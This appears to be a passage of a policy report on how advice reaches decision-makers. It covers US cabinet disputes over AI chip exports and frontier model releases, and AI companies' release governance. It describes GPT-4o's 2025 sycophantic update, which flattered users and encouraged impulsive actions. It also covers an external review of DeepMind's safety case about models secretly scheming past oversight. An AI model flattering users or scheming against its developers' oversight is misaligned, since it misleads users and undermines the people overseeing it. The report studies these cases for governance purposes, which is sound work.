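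The national security adviser usually checks on such orders, but Rubio, who held that post, also ran the State Department, had overseen the memo and supported Bessent. He may have been right on the substance, but Lutnick had no neutral official to take his objections to, which gave him more reason to go to the president alone. Rhodium Group, a research firm, had already said the administration was pursuing conflicting chip policies in parallel because the White House, the National Security Council and Commerce coordinated poorly.

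Commerce's investigators also had facts that the rest of the government and its allies needed. In September 2025, Singapore's government asked for American help with its own inquiry, and it says it received "limited information or assistance". Cabinet members can debate a suspect company without learning what foreign police know about it.

### Exposure and delay

Rival officials brought the problem to the president. If Rubio, Bessent and Hegseth had shared Lutnick's view, Trump would probably have heard in May only that action against Megaspeed risked a trade war. Their persistence also kept the question open through the summer, and Congress and the public learned of the delay from leaks. By most accounts, everyone in the room except Lutnick agreed by November, so the Cabinet was not suffering from polythink at that point.

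The same rivalry may have slowed the response. Bessent and Lutnick had both wanted to be Treasury secretary and had since competed to be the president's leading economic advisor. Lutnick may have discounted a warning about Megaspeed because it came from Bessent's side. However, a unanimous Cabinet would have acted faster only if it had agreed with Bessent. The delay came mostly from Commerce's control of the list, and a commerce secretary with no personal rival could have caused the same delay.

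Trump's own doubts could also explain the delay. He spoke warmly of relations with China, defended Lutnick's caution and did not publicly object when months passed without a listing. If he told Bessent's group to proceed and then told Lutnick privately that there was no hurry, Lutnick was following the president's wishes and the other officials had misunderstood his decision. Lyndon Johnson's advisors on Vietnam similarly struggled to tell whether a request for options was sincere.

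The harm from waiting is uncertain too. According to the joint statement, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so a listing in May 2026 would mainly have affected other suppliers and warned similar companies. The data centres that already had chips could have kept renting them to Chinese customers until the November rule. The Justice Department had also reportedly asked Commerce to pause its own case, which might have made officials cautious about a public listing. Neither Lutnick's reported argument nor Trump's explanation included this.

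No one can separate the effect of the 5 November debate from the effect of the news that followed. Within a week, reporters had published the warning about Huang, Commerce's inaction and Nvidia's approach to Kessler, and lawmakers in both parties had promised investigations. Trump had reportedly approved action twice before without that pressure, and Commerce had not acted. Senators can ask Lutnick on 17 December whether the president ever told him to wait.

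## Divided White House advice on frontier model releases

The Commerce Department also has a say in which American AI models reach the public. Donald Trump's administration took office promising to stay out of the AI industry's way, and for more than a year companies alone decided who could use a new model and when. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented speed, and gave only a handful of partners access. The announcement alarmed officials. By July they were influencing who got the newest models first, while the president's advisors disagreed about whether the government should do this and which office should be in charge.

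### From a shelved draft to a signed order

In May the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Caputo and Curi reported that under the draft, companies would voluntarily share new models with the government at least 90 days before release. They also reported that the "convoluted" drafting had exposed how conflicted the administration was. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that late in May the White House invited AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it.

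Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The government's early access shrank from 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials who had to be consulted. The 30-day period may reflect a judgment about how long testing takes or a compromise between camps.

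The shorter window could greatly reduce what the president learns. Suppose, as in the earlier release example, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and that testers with 90 days would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do, they have only a 26 per cent chance in 30 days and a 13 per cent chance in 14. When they report nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent after 90 days, 42 per cent after 30 and 46 per cent after 14. Real testers probably find the obvious flaws early, so a shorter window would reduce their chances by less than this, and extra staff could make up some of the difference.

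The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and cybersecurity. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the NSA was to lead a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and determine which models counted as "covered". The Treasury was to lead work on a framework for companies to disclose their models. Both tasks were due by 1 August. The order did not define a covered model or make clear who had the staff to do the technical work. Trump also stated in the order that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

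### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's account. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could cover people in the United States because American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

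The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so Anthropic could not respond to it before acting. The foreign employees who lost access may have included people who could have explained or fixed the problem.

According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Access returned the next day. By then the government had also intervened with Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said officials had requested the limited release. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

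A White House official told CNBC that month that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes what is in practice a licensing system. Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, so the two articles represent one opinion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's aims, reached the same conclusion. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order really set up a system of preapproval.

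They infer this from the order of events. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier it had seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models without warning. OpenAI might have agreed to the limits even without that shutdown. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that cooperating was the best route to wider access, although it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

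The public record does not show who urged Trump or Lutnick to withdraw the Anthropic models. An American official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but this does not identify who recommended it. It is also unclear who argued for restoring the models, or what changed in those eighteen days. Anthropic may have added safeguards, or officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. In the second case, somebody gave the government poor advice on 12 June, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone challenged it.

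The advisors' general views do not establish their positions on a specific action. An advisor who dislikes regulation could still favour action against one dangerous model, and one who wants orderly reviews could object to a sudden ban. The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the administration moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress thinks this history is reason for suspicion, but accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

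### Whether to oversee, and who should do it

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published on 6 October, describes the camps most clearly. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks, Trump's former AI policy coordinator, or "czar", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that new rules would slow model development or reduce competition among developers.

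*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks publicly told OpenAI and Anthropic that if they really thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down themselves without using the government to restrain their competitors. Some of his allies suspect that the leading companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that protect their position. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, and the danger would remain. Sacks could reply that a company would also say this if it wanted the government to hold back its rivals. A president would need evidence about the models themselves to choose between these accounts.

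Bessent and Wiles made most of their arguments for oversight in private, so those arguments are harder to reconstruct. Bessent's department had a direct interest, since the June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for information about AI-related software vulnerabilities. That job may have given him a better view of the danger, and also a reason to emphasise it. One commentary, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, called the order a major win for the safety camp and a loss for Sacks's. That reading rests on the text of the order, which did not settle who would run the reviews.

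The second quarrel was over control of AI policy. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the Commerce Department competing for influence with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs. A source called Kratsios's office a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. Commerce controls export licences and the government's AI testing centre. By October it was also managing the voluntary reviews, although the June order had named the Treasury and the NSA as leads. A White House spokesperson called the report of a rift "fake news" and said the president's team was working closely together.

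Axios reported in early September that the administration was also debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks opposed any new regulator, saying that a "thicket" of existing laws already applied to AI. A White House official said the United States would press other countries not to create new regulators. It is unclear whether the official spoke for one camp or whether the administration wanted to keep the option of a new regulator open only at home.

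The companies the reviews would cover also helped design them. The White House finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Caputo and Curi reported that it covered only closed models, models whose files the developer does not publish, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30 days, a developer would have to restrict its own employees' access and log everyone who used the model. Nvidia, which favours open models, had staff at the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained.

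This does not show that Nvidia won the exemption, since officials may have judged that the strongest models were all closed. But the exempted releases are the ones that nobody can undo. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours only because customers used it on computers that Anthropic controlled.

### A task force and a coordinator

Senior officials met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (17 September 2026). Meanwhile, Trump was publicly dismissing safety warnings. In Ireland on 13 September, he blamed them on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

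He then created a task force on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. If the 120 days began in early October, they should end around the start of February 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its co-chairs, is a former Silicon Valley investor who heads the government's personnel office. He told Curi that the worst thing officials could do was assume that knowledge about AI would not change and write rules that later had unintended consequences. He also thought existing securities law could partly fill the role of a regulator, because a company that misled investors about an outside audit, or about what safety staff had told its board, would face serious legal trouble.

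Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar to coordinate the work. Clayton had told senators that AI was an opportunity and a threat and that "you better get your arms around it". *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) also reports that he did not think pausing American development was a good strategy. Clayton therefore had something in common with each camp, and experience bringing together the work of eighteen intelligence agencies.

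Wiles had been doing much of the coordinating until then. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the undisputed manager of White House AI policy for eight months, directing the many departments and agencies involved. She was still in her post when Curi described the camps in early October, so the administration lost its most effective coordinator soon after announcing the task force and had to fill the gap.

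Wiles favoured some oversight, so she was not a neutral broker. This may have mattered less than in most jobs because the chief of staff has no department to expand and can speak for the president. Clayton's formal title is clearer than hers was, but he has to coordinate Cabinet colleagues while running the intelligence agencies. He had also sided against Lutnick in the dispute over chip exports, so Lutnick may not trust him as a broker.

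### The testing centre

Every camp needs evidence about what a new model can do. The government gets it mainly from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a recently renamed Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since.

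Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed because some officials had dismissed the risks. PYMNTS quotes him as saying this led to an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models the government would approve. Khan served the other party, but the budget and turnover support his point about staffing.

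In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

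Critics fear that political appointees or the industry could get the centre's findings softened or suppressed. Defenders answer that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The defence has some merit, since caveats are less likely to be lost when test results go directly to the president. CAISSI would not have been independent in Commerce either, because it answered there to Lutnick, a participant in these disputes. The move mainly changes which participant the testers answer to. It could make things worse if they report informally, because Commerce and the Treasury would not know what the testers had told the White House.

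A stronger protection would be to give every camp the same full results at the same time, so that an advisor who left out an awkward finding could expect a rival to mention it. CAISSI used to publish some of its reports, which gave everyone the same results at once, but it stopped, and by August members of Congress were asking why. There are good reasons for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. The White House could classify those details and still give the whole report to every task force official with a security clearance.

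The White House has also ordered the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on AI's risks. The report will add little if the council's experts rely on CAISSI's tests.

### How the arrangement compares with George's conditions

Alexander George wanted advisors with sufficiently diverse views. The two camps disagree, but only within a narrow range. The most cautious position that Curi attributes to any official is voluntary review and some further oversight. In September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and some attended a White House lunch with Trump that month. Trump may have heard their case there, but none of the advisors named in these accounts argued for it. George would have had the custodian recruit someone to do so, even if only to make the others explain why they rejected it.

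He also wanted the advocates to have comparable influence, information and staff. Commerce has the licensing power, the testing centre and the reviews, so its secretary can act on his own views, while the others must persuade him or the president. Kratsios's office gains some of Commerce's information if the testers report to him. Sacks has no department, but he has a public following and Trump listens to him. Bessent has a large department and a written mandate, but the reviews still moved to Commerce.

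The president must take part in the debate and regulate it. Trump postponed the first order and then signed a version with a shorter window, so he seems to have weighed the two sides at least once. But he has also called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax, and advisors who hear that may tone down their warnings to him, as Johnson's advisors may have done on Vietnam. Kupor called differing views "totally fine", but he also said that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. Mintz and Wayne would expect officials who agree on that goal to argue more productively about the means. But an advisor who thinks winning quickly is itself dangerous may keep quiet.

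Advisors need time to answer each other. The task force has a generous 120 days, while the June withdrawal took effect on the evening of the letter. Anthropic's models were already in use, so officials who feared an immediate danger had some reason to act first and debate it afterwards. But they could still have told the company what the problem was within a day or two. The reviews of later models fall between these cases. Thirty days is enough for a debate if the test results arrive early, but companies were reportedly encouraged to hand over versions as close as possible to the final product. This makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to change anything if they go badly.

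Clayton does not quite fit George's idea of a custodian, because he has stated views, though moderate ones, and runs agencies that supply part of the evidence. Burke's looser standard would allow this if Clayton is open with the other advisors about his advice. Caputo and Curi reported that various officials would share the reviews, with no single office in charge. That could bring several kinds of expertise to each model, but nobody would have a clear duty to make sure the president sees objections.

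Kupor's warning about rigid rules is a fair argument against fixing technical thresholds in law, since a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones today may not do so next year. It is a less persuasive defence of deciding each case differently. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that executives at AI companies, many of whom had wanted less regulation, told Politico the ad hoc approach harmed them more than anything Biden had proposed. The administration could keep technical standards flexible and still settle in advance who must see the test results, how long a company has to reply, and who records the advice that led to a decision.

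## Advice and challenge in AI companies' release decisions

Officials may now influence when an American model is released, but its developer still decides whether it is ready. A person inside the company who doubts that it is ready may have the power to advise, challenge or block. An advisor gives the decision-maker an opinion. A challenger can raise an objection that the decision-maker has to answer before going ahead. Someone with the power to block can stop the release until they withdraw their objection or a higher authority overrules them.

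OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle the most severe risks from its models. Under all three, many people can advise on a release, but hardly anyone except senior executives and directors can block one.

### Who reviews a model and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document about legal duties. Staff test each major new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. If the model has crossed a danger threshold,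 the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms. Short terms bring in fresh views, but members who want another term have a reason not to annoy the person whose launch they are assessing. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, according to the April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

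OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. According to OpenAI's *Update on Safety and Security Practices*, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives regular reports and reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a 2024 model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, which made it more independent of him. Directors also have a legal reason to resist commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. But formal authority over a chief executive can be hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days.

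Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In-house experts draft each report, and the company collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive this criticism along with the report, so the drafters cannot distort the executives' information by choosing which objections they see.

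The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release plans. The officer's duties include approving release decisions, which seems to include the power to block a release, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for release depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

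Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is much less specific. Before an outside release of a model with dangerous abilities, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. For the most dangerous abilities, staff must also write a safety case. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or official, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, calls the section thin. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate council of senior managers and directors advises on long-term questions.

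| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | In-house experts | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually also outsiders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| May object | The group, and any employee who reports a breach | Reviewers, and any employee who reports a breach | Reviewers, through unspecified "escalation procedures" |
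| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Can overrule or withhold approval | Board | Board and trust, in cases that rest on competitors' risks | Not specified |

Ordinary employees have some protection at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the complete Risk Report, accepts anonymous complaints, promises not to retaliate, and lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These channels mainly serve people who think the company has broken its own policy. An engineer who thinks a launch follows the policy but is unwise can say so, though neither company promises a reply.

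### How twelve companies scored

Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

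The scores were especially low for roles that could challenge management. Banks commonly employ a chief risk officer, a senior manager who advises other executives on risk and questions their decisions. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having a dedicated executive of this kind; G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's procedures. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

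These scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect how much a company listens to its risk officer or head of safety in practice. The scoring also involved judgment, and several of the assessors had helped write the earlier proposal that the benchmark came from. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks. Even so, governance was the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. A company that adopted the best practice among them on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

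### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, even though testers at the company had sensed a real fault in it. OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

Before each update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step they called "vibe checks". This time the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

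The testers had noticed a change in tone and style but had not identified it as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Staff had discussed this risk for some time, but no test before launch measured it. Managers therefore had to choose between favourable metrics and the testers' vague unease, and they relied on the metrics.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later admitted that it had made the wrong decision.

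The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. As one change in the update, OpenAI had trained the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. The company thought this had weakened the influence of another training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People often like agreeable answers, so a model trained to win their approval would also do well in a trial that measured it. Because the training and the trial both relied on users' approval, the trial could miss a flaw that the training had introduced, much as two intelligence offices can make the same error by relying on the same mistaken report.

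Suppose, for example, that one update in ten has such a fault, and that trial users like 80 per cent of both faulty and sound updates. A good trial result then leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 15 per cent of sound ones. Out of 200 updates, they would be uneasy about 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 27 of the 180 sound ones, so their unease raises the chance of a fault to 12 in 39, or about 31 per cent. The testers' unease would therefore be more useful than the trial result for detecting the fault, even though it is less precise.

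OpenAI's managers could not have known these rates, and a company that held back every update that bothered somebody would release very little. But managers can still ask uneasy testers to find examples, and delay the release for a few days while they look. In OpenAI's published accounts, nobody ordered a test to find out what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These promises changed which evidence could stop a launch, but OpenAI did not announce that testers could stop one themselves, so they still had to persuade the same managers.

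The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in the decision. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised nine days before the launch, covers updates to existing models mainly when they bring a large jump in ability. The revision had also moved persuasion risks from the framework to other policies. A change to how a product responded to hundreds of millions of people therefore went through an informal review, because OpenAI's most formal review applied to possible catastrophes.

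### What a power to block would change

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a model for AI companies. Before lift-off, the launch director polls each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument first. They also describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory, and stress that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it.

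If five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a hidden danger in a model, they will stop its launch 83 per cent of the time when one objection is enough and 16 per cent of the time when a majority must object. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound models, the single-objection rule holds up 23 per cent of them, compared with about 0.1 per cent under majority rule. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, so separate vetoes would add little if all five read the same test report.

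Delaying a rocket launch by a day usually does less harm than launching a faulty rocket, and the same is often true of releasing a model. An unlimited veto is harder to defend, because one stubborn reviewer could keep a sound model off the market for months. OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents this. A company could instead let a senior reviewer hold a launch for a fixed period, such as a week, and require the chief executive to answer the objection in writing before overruling it. The reviewer could then challenge a release as well as advise on it, while the decision would stay with the chief executive, who is responsible for it.

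Such a rule could still become a formality if nobody uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions changed after a challenge and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. They warn against counting only the stops, since a careful company may have few. Whoever raises the challenge should also have pay and promotion prospects that do not depend on the launch, but few employees of a company that sells models are in that position.

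### When competitors will not wait

A company can also bind itself in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under such a rule, a worried employee only has to show that adequate safeguards are missing, without persuading anyone that the danger outweighs the revenue.

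Anthropic abandoned that commitment in February 2026. It argues that one developer's pause may make the world less safe if others continue, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

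Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate its own research if it has a clear lead over competitors. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, in which case it will match their precautions. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, and says it might pause in other cases too.

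The other two companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models are already available with weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards decline across the industry, since each company can truthfully claim to be no worse than the others even as all of them get worse.

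These clauses make the choice of advisors more important. Whoever describes what competitors are doing can now help justify a release, and the people who follow competitors most closely may be the ones who want to launch. Anthropic's requirement that the board and trust approve such cases is reasonable, but it would protect better if someone outside the product team checked the claims about competitors, because directors have few ways to test them.

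### An outside challenge to Google DeepMind

An outsider can question assumptions that everybody inside a company shares. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an example. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the research group SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London examined it, each working about a day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

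The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then broke the argument into claims and evidence, worked out how a model used inside Google could cause harm, and argued for the opposite conclusion. This last step resembles dialectical inquiry, except that the reviewers had no release plan of their own.

Several gaps concerned basic definitions. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The company had also not made clear whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in any decision.

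The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's central premise that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everybody else. They cited two accidents in which ordinary controls had failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

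These examples weaken the premise without refuting it. Nobody at either company was trying to cause harm and hide it, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure exceeded the threshold and shows that one bad change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. Google DeepMind had supported its premise with a short comparison between AI models and human employees, which the reviewers considered an intuition with little evidence.

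The reviewers recommend that developers tell outsiders which decision the safety case supports, how long it remains valid, and what the system and its surroundings look like. Reviewers should then do their own analysis of how harm could arise and compare it with the developer's. One of their techniques, a formal method for weighing evidence, mainly helped them structure their thinking, and its results were not directly useful.

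The review could have only a limited effect because it appeared in April 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3. The reviewers worked from published documents and could not see the engineering records that might have answered some of their objections. Their challenge was serious, but nobody at Google DeepMind had to respond to it before releasing anything.

Anthropic must get a full outside review when a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out information that a reasonable researcher would need. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see almost everything, have about 30 days to comment publicly, and can criticise the company freely as long as they protect confidential information. But they receive the report after the executives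 have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic calls this an experiment and hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board sees the report.

### Proposals for independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to routinely check developers' safety and security claims, using confidential information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They could therefore examine whether an advisory group's objections ever change a launch, which tests of the model alone would not show.

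The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors depend less on what the company tells them as the level rises. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers generally. They say the most advanced companies should soon move to the second, which involves more confidential information. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

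One objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, one that is too critical may lose the contract. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want policymakers to set up a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron. These measures would reduce the dependence but not remove it while developers pay the auditors. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work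 if companies adopted it.

Limited access is a second difficulty. Developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. Employee-level access would let evaluators see problems while staff could still fix them. It could also make evaluators behave like colleagues over time, as happens to inspectors who spend years at one bank. The pledges would not give evaluators any power to stop a release.

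Companies' strongest objection is delay. A three-month review of each model would be too slow for developers that release several in a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing what changes slowly less often than what changes quickly. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor products automatically in between. Their conclusions would expire when the underlying assumptions no longer held. This would reduce the delay, but a thorough review of a new model would still take time that a competitor might use to get ahead.

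Finally, an audit can turn into a checklist. Anthropic already commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do (Anthropic 2026, log of policy changes). A checklist would easily catch the late tests. The omitted techniques matter more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and only an auditor who understands the tests and has time to question them is likely to notice.

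## Incidents inside AI companies: what decision-makers were told

After an incident, a leader usually has to learn what happened from people who were involved. Some of them may have caused it, and others may want the leader gone. Two episodes have left enough evidence to trace some, but not all, of what decision-makers were told: OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023, and the disclosures in 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

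### The OpenAI board in November 2023

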